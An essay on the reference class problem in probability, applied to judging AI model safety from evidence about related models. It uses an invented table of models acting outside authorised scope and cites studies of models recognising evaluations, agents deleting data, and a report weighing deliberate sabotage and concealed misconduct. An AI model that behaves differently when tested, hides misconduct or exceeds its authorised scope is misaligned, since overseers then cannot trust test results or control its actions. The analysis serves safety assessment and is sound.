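# The reference class problem in judging the safety of AI models

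## An AI model and the classes it belongs to

People usually estimate the chance that a thing will behave in some way from how often similar things have done so. Those similar things are the reference class, and inferring a probability for one member from the frequency in the class is called direct inference. But a thing belongs to many classes at once, and the behaviour may be common in one and rare in another. This difficulty in probability theory is called the reference class problem, a name given by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

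Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, imagine a weather forecaster whose forecasts of sun have been wrong one time in twenty. If that record is a guide to the future, she can be 95% confident in her next forecast of sun. But suppose it is April, and her April forecasts have been wrong one time in four. That record would give 75% confidence instead. Both records are correct, but the April record fits the case more closely, though it may cover only a dozen days.

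People who judge the safety of AI models meet the same difficulty whenever they draw on evidence from other models, which they do often. These models are large language models, which write text, answer questions and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer. We call the model being judged the target model, and assume that it is in service and that nobody has altered it since its release. The second assumption does not always hold. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company that builds on another firm's model may find that the supplier has changed it without notice. The record from before the change then belongs to a different, though closely related, model.

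### How models come to be related

A language model is a large network of numerical weights, which developers adjust by training the model in stages. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages in order. In the first, pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other material over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Completing this stage once is called a pretraining run. It produces a base model, which can continue a text plausibly but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Developers train it to do both in post-training, by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding it for outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify.

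Pretraining takes most of the time and money, so it makes sense to build several models from one base. The Allen Institute for AI has published the whole training history of its Olmo 3 family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days of pretraining and nine of post-training for the larger version. The institute made a Think variant, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct variant, which answers directly. At the smaller size it also made RL-Zero variants, whose post-training used reward alone. Models that come from the same pretraining run form a class that shares a base.

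Some models built on the same base also share part of their post-training. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the smaller Instruct model began from an early version of Think, while the RL-Zero models began from the base. Think and this Instruct model therefore share some post-training that the RL-Zero models lack, but a count of "models on this base" treats them all alike.

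A recipe is the data and procedure used to train a model. Two runs of the same recipe produce different models, because each run starts from random weights and takes its data in random order. The seed is the number that fixes those choices, though small irregularities in how the chips compute can also affect a run. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how alike such models behave. The study took 75 small base models, three seeds for each of 25 pretraining recipes, and put each through the same safety post-training twice, with the examples in a different order the second time. All 150 resulting models share a post-training method, and each shares its base with exactly one other. A class defined by training method, meaning the same post-training recipe on any base, can therefore include models from many classes defined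 by a shared base.

A capability tier groups models with similar scores on tests of general ability, regardless of ancestry. Tiers are useful because the harm a model can do depends in part on what it is able to do. But whether two models belong to the same tier depends on which tests define it. Ettinger and colleagues compare their best model with Qwen 3 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The two score 96.2 and 95.4 on a set of mathematics problems and 80.6 and 80.8 on a set of competition problems, but 68.1 and 37.3 on one test of following precise instructions.

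Models from the same developer form a further class. They tend to share staff, data sources, safety practices and testing habits, even when they have different bases and recipes. Some models are also related in ways that none of these classes captures. In distillation, for instance, developers train one model on the outputs of another, which may come from a different firm. The Olmo Instruct models were trained partly on material from OpenAI's GPT models. Outsiders often can't tell which models are related because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, little is public about how most of the leading models were made.

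### Why a safety argument draws on other models

A safety argument, usually called a "safety case" in the literature, is a structured case, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. The term comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives that the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. Its example of an objective is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. The burden of proof lies with the developer, since the reader should presume the system unsafe until convinced. Several leading developers now refer to safety cases in their risk policies, according to the November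 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, although few organisations have adopted them and experts dispute whether they suit general-purpose AI.

The top claim of such an argument is normally a yes or no ("deploying this system does not pose unacceptable risk"), but confidence in it comes in degrees. Barrett and colleagues worked through a small fragment of an argument about cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to hold. They needed about 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% confidence in the whole. A component that rests on how other models have behaved needs the same level of confidence.

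Testing the target model alone, however thoroughly, covers only some of the situations it will meet in service, and Bengio and colleagues report that results before release do not reliably predict risk in the real world. Rare behaviour is especially easy to miss. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical test set holds hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas models in service process billions a day. If a behaviour arises once in 100,000 queries, a test of 1,000 queries will miss it about 99 times in 100, but a day with a billion queries will produce it about 10,000 times. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports the same weakness in tests that imitate real conversations.

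Jones and colleagues offer a partial remedy that needs data only from the target model. They measure how close each test query comes to drawing out the behaviour, and extrapolate from the queries that come closest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. But the method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries the model receives in service.

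The target may also recognise that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed twelve models 746 transcripts, some from safety and ability tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. These results show that the models can often tell tests from real use when asked outright, but Li and colleagues did not measure whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. If it does for some models, a clean result on the target is weaker evidence than it looks.

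Tests of other models have the same defects as tests of the model being judged, but an older related model can also have a record of actual use. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, considers the danger that the model might, on its own initiative, tamper with the work of an organisation that relies on it. Earlier Claude models had been in wide and sometimes high-stakes use. Anthropic reasons that if any of them had been coherently pursuing harmful goals, warning signs would probably have appeared, and none did. Because Opus 4.6 resembles its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.5, in training and capability, Anthropic concludes that it too is very unlikely to have such goals.

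Anthropic notes that this reasoning requires a predecessor that is similar in training, not dramatically less capable, and free of warning signs despite close scrutiny, so it cannot be relied on for every future model. It would also fail if a model avoided all detectable misconduct for many months to avoid being caught, which Anthropic thinks is very unlikely at present. An earlier Anthropic report (2025) used the same kind of reasoning on a smaller scale. The evidence came mainly from Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic extended the conclusion to Opus 4.1 because it met stated criteria for similarity. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that report in October 2025 and agreed that the risk from both models was low, partly because of experience with previous models.

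The argument for Opus 4.6 uses two reference classes: all the models that Anthropic's standard practices have produced, and the single model most closely related to Opus 4.6. Both classes had clean records, so nobody had to choose between them.

### Models and situations

The question "How often do models do this?" can be about the share of situations in which one model shows the behaviour or the share of models in a class that show it at all. Jones and colleagues study the share of situations. Their basic quantity is the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query to a given model produces the behaviour. Averaging it over the queries in a particular use gives that model's rate across situations. An inference from a class of models to the target model starts from the share of models, with each model counted once.

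Two groups of models can show a behaviour at the same average rate even when the share of models that show it is very different. Suppose that in one group of ten, one model oversteps its instructions in every situation and the other nine never do, while in a second group of ten, each model does so in one situation out of ten. Averaged over models and situations, the rate is 10% in both groups, but the share of models that show the behaviour is 10% in the first and 100% in the second. Someone about to deploy an eleventh model of the same sort faces quite different prospects in the two cases. Testing one model in ten thousand more situations would give a very precise estimate of how often that model oversteps its instructions, but it would still provide only one case from its class.

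Whether a model counts as showing the behaviour depends on how often it oversteps and how long the test is. If a model oversteps with probability *p* in each situation, independently, it will overstep at least once in *n* situations with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1%, that is about 39% with 50 situations and over 99% with 500. The shares of models that show the behaviour are therefore comparable only when every model has faced the same set of situations.

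### An invented example

In this example, the behaviour is acting outside authorised scope, such as when an agent with permission to repair one file deletes several others. Some of the real transcripts that Li and colleagues collected show coding agents taking unauthorised actions, straying beyond their task or destroying data. The numbers in this example are invented. Two hundred other models have taken a standard set of tests that the target has not yet taken. A model counts as showing the behaviour if it acts outside its authorised scope at least once in the set.

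| Class | Models tested | Models that acted outside scope | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same base as the target | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Same training method | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Same capability tier | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| All tested models | 200 | 20 | 10% |

Every count in the table is correct, and the target belongs in every row. The three narrower classes all lie within the 200, and a model may belong to two of them, so the sum of the rows is not meaningful. No other tested model matches the target on base, method and tier together, so that combined class is empty and a frequency cannot be calculated for it.

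Running the test set on the target would show what it does in these tests, but not what it does in situations the set omits or when it has no reason to suspect a test. Until someone runs it, the four records give four different estimates of the chance that the target acts outside its authorised scope.

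## The reference class problem from Venn to Hájek

### Venn's John Smith

The English logician John Venn described this kind of disagreement in a book first published in 1866. He asked whether John Smith, a man of fifty, will live to sixty-one. If eight out of ten men of fifty live another eleven years, Smith's age gives him an 80% chance. But Smith is also English and has consumption (tuberculosis). Consumptives die younger than other men, and the English may live longer or shorter lives than people of other nations, so each of these facts puts Smith in another class with its own survival rate. Nothing about Smith himself shows which class to use. Venn thought people overlook this because they habitually see a person under one description, such as his age.

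Ordinary logic does not have this difficulty. Suppose Smith is thirty, lives in India and has cancer, and we ask whether he will live another twenty years. If no man with such a cancer lives another five, he will not. Knowing that some men, or some residents of India, live to fifty leaves the question open. A statement without exceptions either settles the question or has no bearing on it, and two true ones cannot imply opposite answers.

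However, the proportions in different classes can support conflicting predictions. When Venn asks instead whether Smith will live one more year, he supposes that 98 in 100 men of thirty do, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. Smith belongs to all three classes, and all three figures can be correct, but someone who relied on the first would be almost sure that he would survive the year, while someone who relied on the last would expect him to die.

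Venn considered the conflict mild when one class lies inside another, such as Englishmen within mankind, and serious when the classes only partly overlap, as in his example of consumptive Englishmen who travel to Madeira. In both cases he held that the statistics give only the average over a long series of similar men and no information about Smith as an individual. Two tables can therefore give different averages without contradiction, because they describe different series. A figure from a single table does not belong to Smith either, though we tend to treat it as his when we have no other table.

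An insurer can accept this answer because insurers sell thousands of policies and care about the total. It is less useful to someone making one decision about one man, or one model. Venn's answer also applies when the classes agree. Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6 used two classes with clean records, and on Venn's view each record describes only its own class, however closely the two match.

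### Reichenbach and the frequency view

Reichenbach gave the problem its now-standard statement in 1949, according to Devanesan's *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023). To find the probability of a single future event, Reichenbach wrote, "we must first incorporate the case in a suitable reference class". But the event fits into many classes, and these give different probabilities.

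This is awkward for anyone who thinks, as Reichenbach did, that a probability is a frequency. A frequency is the number of times something happens divided by the number of cases. In the class that contains only Smith, the frequency of survival to sixty-one is either 0 or 1, and nobody will know which until he dies or reaches that age. Larger classes give more useful numbers, but Smith belongs to many of them, and their frequencies differ. So if probability is frequency, "the probability that Smith lives to sixty-one" does not refer to a single number.

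Richard von Mises, who developed one of the main frequency theories, accepted that a single case has no probability at all. Reichenbach thought that people need a number in order to act, so he allowed a single case to have a probability in a fictitious sense, taken from its class. He therefore had to choose a class. James Fetzer, in *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case ‘Probabilities’*, thought this choice was perhaps the hardest problem for Reichenbach's theory. Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, as Thorn (2019) explains in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*.

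Reichenbach defined probability as the value that a frequency approaches in an endless sequence of cases, rather than the frequency in a finite group. This avoids some oddities of small groups, but it also makes the order of the cases matter. Suppose survivals and deaths alternate, so that the share of survivals approaches one half. The same cases can be reordered with two deaths after each survival, without ever running out of either. The share then approaches one third, so a frequentist of this kind has to choose a sequence as well as a class.

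### Hájek's argument

Many philosophers concluded that the problem was fatal to the frequency view and that other accounts of probability were free of it. In 2007 Alan Hájek argued that the other accounts have the same problem. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. An event can be classified in several ways, and its probability can change with the classification.
2. Any account that explains where probabilities come from must relate an event to something else, such as a class, a list of possible cases, a body of evidence or a type of experiment.
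3. The same event can be related to several such things, and the account does not single out one of them.
4. Accounts that avoid this say too little to explain why probability should guide what anyone believes or does.

It follows that every account of probability informative enough to be useful has its own reference class problem. Venn's work makes the first step hard to dispute, so the argument depends on whether the other three hold for each of the main alternatives to the frequency account.

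The oldest alternative is the classical account, on which a probability is the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones. The answer then depends on how we divide the possibilities into cases. In an example that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen made well known, a factory produces cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and we want to know the chance that the next cube has an edge of 1 cm or less. If all lengths are equally possible, the chance is 1/2. But these same cubes have faces of 1 cm² or less, and the faces range up to 4 cm², so if all areas are equally possible, the chance is 1/4. If all volumes are equally possible, it is 1/8, since these cubes have volumes of 1 cm³ or less and the volumes range up to 8 cm³.

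On the logical account, a probability measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a conclusion. Rudolf Carnap, its best-known defender in the twentieth century, studied a family of rules for calculating this. Suppose that a language distinguishes *k* kinds of case, and that *m* of the *n* cases observed so far were of a certain kind. The probability that the next case is of that kind is

(*m* + *λ*/*k*) / (*n* + *λ*)

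where *λ* sets how much evidence it takes to move the estimate away from equal shares. Take *λ* = 2 and the twenty models in our example that share the target's training method, six of which acted outside their authorised scope. If the language distinguishes only staying within scope from going outside it, the rule gives 7/22, or about 32%. If it distinguishes four kinds of conduct, and going outside scope is one of them, the rule gives 6.5/22, or about 30%. With this much evidence, the choice of language hardly matters. The choice of evidence matters more, since the sixty models in the target's capability tier give about 21% in the two-kind language.

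Carnap's answer was to use all the evidence one has. For the target, that means its base, training method and tier together. No tested model has that combination, so *n* = 0 and the rule gives 1/*k*, which is 50% in one language and 25% in the other. The estimate for this narrowest class therefore depends entirely on how we describe the possible outcomes. A more elaborate rule could give weight to similar models, but someone would have to decide which similarities matter and how much.

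Karl Popper's propensity account treats probability as the physical tendency of a repeatable set-up to produce a certain result. A die and the way it is thrown form such a set-up. It is less clear which set-up Smith's next eleven years repeat, because he is a man of fifty, a consumptive and an Englishman. Some later propensity theorists avoid choosing a set-up by tying the tendency to the complete state of the world at the time. This gives a single probability, but nobody could know the complete state or repeat it to see what happens.

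Subjectivists take probabilities to be degrees of belief. Bruno de Finetti required only that a person's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability, which doesn't require a reference class. But as Devanesan points out, someone who is 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow meets this requirement as long as they are 1% sure that it will not. Most subjectivists therefore also require beliefs to match known frequencies or chances. Someone who knows several frequencies for the same case then has to decide which one to match.

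Hájek calls the accounts that escape the problem "no-theory" theories of probability. De Finetti's is the clearest example. It allows Smith's insurer to believe almost anything about Smith, so it cannot explain why the insurer should consult a mortality table. The label seems less fair to the propensity theorists who appeal to the whole state of the world, because they have a theory of what probability is, even though it gives no practical guidance.

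### Is there one true probability?

Hájek separates two questions that the problem combines. The metaphysical question is whether there is one true probability that Smith will live to sixty-one. The epistemological question is which of the available probabilities should guide our beliefs about him.

Hájek answers the metaphysical question by saying that a probability is always the probability of one thing given another. On this view, Smith has one probability of surviving given that he is a consumptive, another given that he is an Englishman, and so on, but no single true probability of surviving. These probabilities do not conflict, just as a passenger's speed relative to the train does not conflict with her speed relative to the ground.

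Textbooks present things the other way round. They start from probabilities that are not conditional on anything and define the probability of *A* given *B* as a ratio:

P(*A* | *B*) = P(*A* and *B*) / P(*B*)

If that definition were right, every conditional probability would depend on unconditional ones, and the problem would return. In an earlier paper, Hájek had collected cases in which the ratio fails although the conditional probability seems clear. One kind arises when *B* has probability zero. If we pick a point on a globe at random, the chance of landing exactly on the equator is zero, so the ratio has no value. Yet given that the point is on the equator, the chance that it is in the western hemisphere is surely one half. Another kind arises when the probability of *B* is undefined. A fair coin has an even chance of landing heads if someone tosses it, even if the probability that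 someone will toss it is undefined. Hájek therefore takes conditional probability as basic.

Hájek admits that the proposal leaves the epistemological question open. An insurer who agrees that every probability is relative to a class still has to quote Smith a price. There will seldom be statistics on men who match Smith in every known respect, so the insurer will seldom have the data to follow the natural suggestion of taking the probability given everything it knows about him.

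Devanesan finds the same difficulty in medicine, in a reply to the philosopher Jonathan Fuller, who had proposed that doctors treat a patient's risk as a degree of belief instead of a physical tendency. Suppose that 3% of some population have a heart attack within ten years. If a doctor knows only that a patient belongs to this population, 3% is the sensible figure. But the patient may also smoke, have diabetes or be an athlete, and the doctor cannot work out how to combine these facts just by treating the risk as a degree of belief. The problem is worse for a patient who takes two drugs whose effects are known only separately, because together the drugs might reinforce each other, cancel out or do harm. Devanesan concludes that without evidence on how the drugs interact, no degree of belief would be rational.

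That seems too strong. The doctor still has to decide whether to prescribe, and the decision will reflect some view of the risk, even if only a range. Devanesan also accepts that people form reasonably accurate judgements about single cases all the time by drawing on several sources. The drug example does show that two correct frequencies need not determine the frequency for the combination, and the same is true of the empty class in our example.

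### Probabilities as predictions

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, challenges Hájek most directly by denying that the reference class problem is a problem. On this view, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which consists of a choice of which features of the situation to consider and a rule that turns those features into a number. A doctor who looks up the cancer rate for women with a certain gene mutation uses such a method, and so does a weather service that runs a large computer simulation.

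One consequence is that even a conditional probability has no single value. Hájek assumed that a frequentist could tell us the probability that Smith lives to sixty-one, given that he is a consumptive Englishman of fifty. But two insurers could agree on that description and get different figures from different mortality tables. Höltgen concludes that the probability depends on the whole method used to calculate it and is never simply a property of the event.

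What makes a method good, for Höltgen, is calibration. A set of predictions *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ is calibrated if they add up to the number of events that actually occur:

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ = *y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₙ

where each *y* is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Calibrated predictions tell us how many events to expect, though not which ones, and this is often enough for good decisions. In one of Höltgen's examples, carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs 1 and being caught in the rain without one costs 3. It is then worth carrying the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated at each level, someone who follows this rule will do better over many days than with any other threshold.

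A method can be calibrated on one set of cases and badly wrong on another. Suppose we give each of the 200 tested models in our example a 10% chance of acting outside its authorised scope. We expect 20 to do so, and 20 did. But we expect only 6 of the 60 models in the target's tier to do so, and 12 did. Of the 20 models that share the target's training method, we expect 2, and 6 did. Höltgen advises choosing a method that we can expect to be calibrated on the sets we care about. A regulator who has to judge every model in the tier has good reason to care about those 60.

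This answers the metaphysical question, because if a probability is something that a method produces, we shouldn't expect there to be only one. It helps much less with the epistemological question, because choosing the set on which to be calibrated is very close to choosing a reference class. Being calibrated on all the classes at once doesn't help either. A method could match the totals in every row of our table and still assign the target any probability, since no tested model shares the target's combination of features. In our example, the rates for the target's training method and its tier, 30% and 20%, fall on opposite sides of Höltgen's umbrella threshold, so a decision with similar stakes would depend on which set we chose.

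Höltgen recognises part of this difficulty. Someone who makes only a few decisions with grave consequences, such as a patient choosing a treatment for breast cancer, cannot count on predictions being calibrated over so few cases. A method's good record still gives some reason to rely on its next prediction, but caution makes more sense here than in deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, similarly distinguish the traditional problem, which concerns one individual's probability, from the problem of making predictions about many individuals at once. They argue that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem for many individuals but cannot solve it for one. Large numbers help because, if two methods disagree about thousands of patients, the outcomes will show that at least one method is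 wrong. A single patient's outcome would show very little. Someone who has to judge one AI model, and can compare it with only a few closely related models, is in much the same position as someone with one patient.

### A model with fixed weights

John Smith's death depends on much that has not happened yet, whereas the target model's weights already exist and, by assumption, nobody is changing them. This difference matters for the metaphysical question. Models usually pick each word partly at random, so the target's answers can vary, but its weights and settings determine how often each answer comes up. The chance that a given query draws out a behaviour therefore has a definite value, even if nobody has measured it. This chance is a propensity in Popper's sense, and we can estimate it by putting the same query to the same model thousands of times.

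Devanesan contrasts a hundred throws of one die, where the frequency is a good guide to the next throw, with a population of patients who differ from one another. The 30% in our table is more like a frequency among patients. Six of the twenty models with the target's training method acted outside their authorised scope, but it does not follow that each of the twenty had a 30% chance of doing so. Perhaps those six would do it on almost every run of the test set and the other fourteen never would. Devanesan notes the same possibility in medicine, where 3% of a population may have heart attacks although each person's chance is either 0 or 1.

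For a model in service, then, the 30% expresses our ignorance of what the model is like. Before training, when the outcome was still open, the same figure could have described the share of runs of a recipe, each with a new seed, that would produce a model that oversteps. After training, the developer has one model with its own tendencies. Tests of that model may give different results on different days, but its underlying rate does not change.

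The metaphysical question therefore has a fairly simple answer here. For a given query and given settings, the target has one true rate, which can be defined without mentioning other models. The epistemological question remains, because until someone measures that rate, any estimate of it has to rely on other evidence.

### Testing the target itself

The obvious objection is that a developer should measure the target model's behaviour directly instead of estimating it from other models. Nobody can find out today whether Smith will be alive in eleven years, but a developer can run the target today, on as many copies as the budget allows.

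The objection is right about our table. The table helps us guess whether the target would act outside its authorised scope in a standard set of tests, and running those tests would show this directly. Anyone who can run them should, and the result would be stronger evidence than all four rows.

But a test result is also a frequency in a class, in this case a class of situations. Suppose the target attempted 500 test tasks and overstepped in 5 of them, a rate of 1%. It had to delete files in 50 of the tasks and overstepped in 4 of those, or 8%. In another 200, a person approved each step, and it overstepped in 1, or 0.5%. A customer now wants to use the target to delete files with a person approving each step, but none of the 500 tasks combined the two. Venn's problem therefore arises for tasks as it did for men, because the customer has three correct frequencies, all from the target itself,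 but none for the case at hand.

This version of the problem is easier to deal with because the developer can write fifty tasks that combine deletion with approval and run them the same day, whereas filling the empty class of models in our example would mean training new ones. This is a good reason to test the target wherever possible.

However, testing is limited by where the test tasks come from. Höltgen shows mathematically that a large sample seldom misrepresents the population it comes from. For instance, if a method's predictions are off by 0.2 on average across a population, fewer than 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 will show an average error below 0.05. But this holds only for the population that supplied the sample, and test tasks are written by testers rather than drawn from customers' tasks. And if the target recognises test tasks and behaves differently on them, adding more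 of the same kind will only make the estimate of its behaviour under test more precise.

To learn how well passing a test predicts good behaviour in deployment, we need models with both test results and deployment records. The model being judged may not have been deployed long enough to show rare behaviour, so most of the evidence will come from older models. Suppose 30 older models passed a test for some unwanted behaviour, and 3 of them later showed it in deployment. Whether 10% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the model being judged will do the same depends on which 30 models they were.

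## A close but small class against a broad but large one

Choosing a class is simplest when the candidates are nested, because everyone then agrees which is closest to the case. Suppose the four models built on the target's base all belong to its capability tier. The invented example then has three nested classes, in which 0 of 4, 12 of 60 and 20 of 200 models acted outside their authorised scope. The class of models that share the target's training method cuts across the others, and such conflicts need separate treatment.

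Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but narrowness and reliability conflict. Every condition we add to the definition of a class makes its members more like the target but leaves fewer of them. In Thorn's later wording, we should use the most specific class whose frequency we can judge with good warrant and fairly precisely, but this doesn't specify how much precision is enough.

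### The case for the narrower class

Philosophers from Venn onwards mostly took the preference for narrow classes for granted. Thorn's *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* tries to justify it. Thorn imagines someone who has to give a probability for every member of a population. This person can sort the members into groups but cannot tell members of the same group apart, and so has to give them all the same probability. Thorn then scores the probabilities against the outcomes. One common score is the squared difference between the two, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. Within any group, the total of these squared differences is smallest when the probability equals the group's own frequency. The best policy is therefore to use the frequency in the narrowest group one can distinguish.

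We can check this on the 200 models. If we give each of them a 10% chance of overstepping, the squared differences add up to 20 × 0.9² + 180 × 0.1² = 18. If we give the 60 models in the target's tier 20% and the other 140 their own frequency of 8/140, or 5.7%, the total falls to about 17.1. The gain is modest, but splitting groups further and using each new group's exact frequency never raises the total.

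Thorn's proof covers all "proper" scores, meaning those under which people expect to do best by reporting the probability they actually hold. It does not cover scoring by the absolute difference between probability and outcome. Twelve of the 60 models in the tier overstepped, so under that score, giving each model a 20% chance of overstepping produces a total error of 19.2, while giving each 0% produces an error of only 12. Thorn concedes that his argument may not persuade anyone who prefers this score.

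Two other limits matter more for judging a model. The proof is about the total score over every member of a group, but a developer may care about only one member. It also assumes that we know each group's frequency exactly. The target is not one of the four tested models on its base, so we need the rate among all the models that developers might build on that base. We know exactly how the four behaved, but they are only a sample of those models. Thorn extends his result to estimated frequencies, but the policy is then only as good as the estimate.

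If we always prefer the narrower class, we end up with the class that contains only the target. As with the class that contains only Smith, we can't learn its frequency without observing what we wanted to predict, so direct inference would never tell us anything new. Some consideration other than narrowness has to stop us earlier. In Reichenbach's rule, that consideration has to be the requirement that the statistics be "reliable".

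### What four clean models can show

A 95% interval gives a range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. The intervals below exclude any rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one, or a count at least as low, would occur less than 2.5% of the time. They treat the tested models as independent random draws from their class.

| Class | Acted outside scope | Share | 95% interval |
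|---|---|---|---|
| Same base as the target | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0% to 60% |
| Same training method | 6 of 20 | 30% | 12% to 54% |
| Same capability tier | 12 of 60 | 20% | 11% to 32% |
| All tested models | 20 of 200 | 10% | 6% to 15% |

When a count is zero, only the upper limit is of interest, and we can put the whole 5% on that side. If the true rate on the target's base is *p*, four models in a row will stay within scope with probability (1 − *p*)⁴. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

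*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

So four clean models are compatible, by the usual standard, with a true rate as high as 53%. If the rate on this base were 20%, the same as in the tier, we would still see four clean models about 41% of the time. Bringing the upper limit below 20% would take 14 clean models with no exceptions, and bringing it below 5% would take 59.

Even twenty cases leave a lot of uncertainty. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a surveillance video on which eighteen of twenty cars go through a red light. This suggests a 90% chance that the defendant's car did the same, but the 95% interval for that share runs from 68% to 99%. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as many.

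### The error of a borrowed rate

The intervals reflect the sampling error in each class but not how much the class differs from the target. To compare the classes properly, we have to put both errors on the same scale.

Let *t* be the target's rate, by which we mean the share of models that would overstep if the developer made the target again many times, each time with a new seed. Let *p* be the true rate in some class, and *s* the share that we observe among *n* tested members. If we use *s* as our estimate of *t*, the error has two parts:

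*s* − *t* = (*s* − *p*) + (*p* − *t*)

Now square both sides and take the average over all the samples of *n* models that we might have drawn. The observed share is right on average, so the product of the two parts averages to zero. The average of (*s* − *p*)² is the variance of a share, *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. This leaves

expected squared error = (*p* − *t*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

The first term is the squared gap between the class and the target, and collecting more members of the same class does not reduce it. The second comes from the small number of models tested. Narrowing the class usually reduces the first term, but it increases the second unless the rate itself changes a great deal.

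Suppose that models built on the target's base have exactly the target's rate, and that this rate is 20%. The gap is then zero, and the expected squared error from using four models is 0.2 × 0.8 / 4 = 0.04. The square root of that is 0.2, so the estimate will typically be off by about 20 percentage points. For the sixty models in the tier, the second term is only 0.16/60, or about 0.0027. The tier therefore gives the smaller error as long as its squared gap is below 0.04 − 0.0027 = 0.0373, which means a gap of less than about 19 percentage points. The four models do better only if the tier's true rate is above about 39% or close to zero. This comparison favours the four models, because it assumes that their class matches the target perfectly.

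The same calculation supports narrowing the class from 200 models to 60. Even if the tier's rate matched the target's exactly, the class of all tested models would give a better estimate only if its rate were within about 4 points of the target's, and the observed rates in the two classes are 10 points apart. In this example, narrowing from all models to the tier improves the estimate, but narrowing further to the base probably doesn't. More models on the same base would make the second step worthwhile. If the tier's rate were 10 points away from the target's, 13 perfectly matched models would be enough to give a better estimate than the tier. If it were 5 points away, it would take 31.

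The formula is hard to use because nobody knows the true gap. The table shows a difference of 20 points between the base and the tier, just over the limit of 19, but that difference includes the sampling error of the four models, which is itself about 20 points. If we picked four models at random from the sixty, all four would be clean 40% of the time. The rate *p* in the second term also has to come from somewhere other than the base class, such as the tier. Estimating it from the base class alone gives 0 × 1 / 4 = 0, as though four clean models involved no sampling error.

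The formula also gives only the error in estimating the target's rate, while the developer wants to know what this one model will do. Even someone who knew that exactly 20% of such models overstep would face an expected squared error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in predicting whether a single one will. That error is the same whichever class we use, so it doesn't affect the choice. But the total error in predicting one model is 0.20 with the four models and about 0.16 with a perfectly matched tier, so a better class improves that prediction only a little, even though it greatly improves our estimate of the rate.

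### What counts as reliable?

Reichenbach did not define "reliable". Hájek considers the word vague and doubts that it means only having a large enough sample. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, partly disagrees, because the guarantees statisticians can give for their methods do depend on sample size. Buchholz suggests that, for someone making predictions, information is reliable to the extent that it leads to accurate ones. The error formula fits this suggestion. It also implies that no fixed number of models makes a class reliable. Four models may be enough when the only alternative is a very distant class, but far too few when a close one is available.

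The philosopher Henry Kyburg, working with Choh Man Teng, compared intervals so that we don't need to know the gap. If the intervals for two nested classes conflict, so that neither lies inside the other, we use the one from the narrower class. If one interval lies inside the other, we use the more precise interval, even when it comes from the broader class. We therefore choose a small class over a large one only when the small class has enough data for the two intervals to conflict.

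In our example, the interval for the base, 0% to 60%, contains the tier's interval of 11% to 32%, so the two don't conflict and we use the more precise figure. The tier's interval overlaps with the one for all tested models, 6% to 15%, but neither contains the other, so we use the interval for the narrower class, which is again 11% to 32%. Kyburg's approach also deals with the class that contains only the target. Until we observe the target, the interval for that class is 0% to 100%, so it can't conflict with any other interval. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* argues that earlier ways of handling such uninformative statements go wrong in some cases, and proposes a modification of Kyburg's approach.

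Christian Wallmann, another philosopher, has two objections to Kyburg and Teng. The first is that tiny changes in the data can produce large changes in the answer. Suppose testers had covered many more models, and the interval for all of them ran from 10.7% to 15%. The tier's interval starts at 10.8%, so the two would conflict, and the answer would still be 11% to 32%. If the interval for all models had started at 10.9% instead, it would have fallen inside the tier's, and the answer would have been 11% to 15%.

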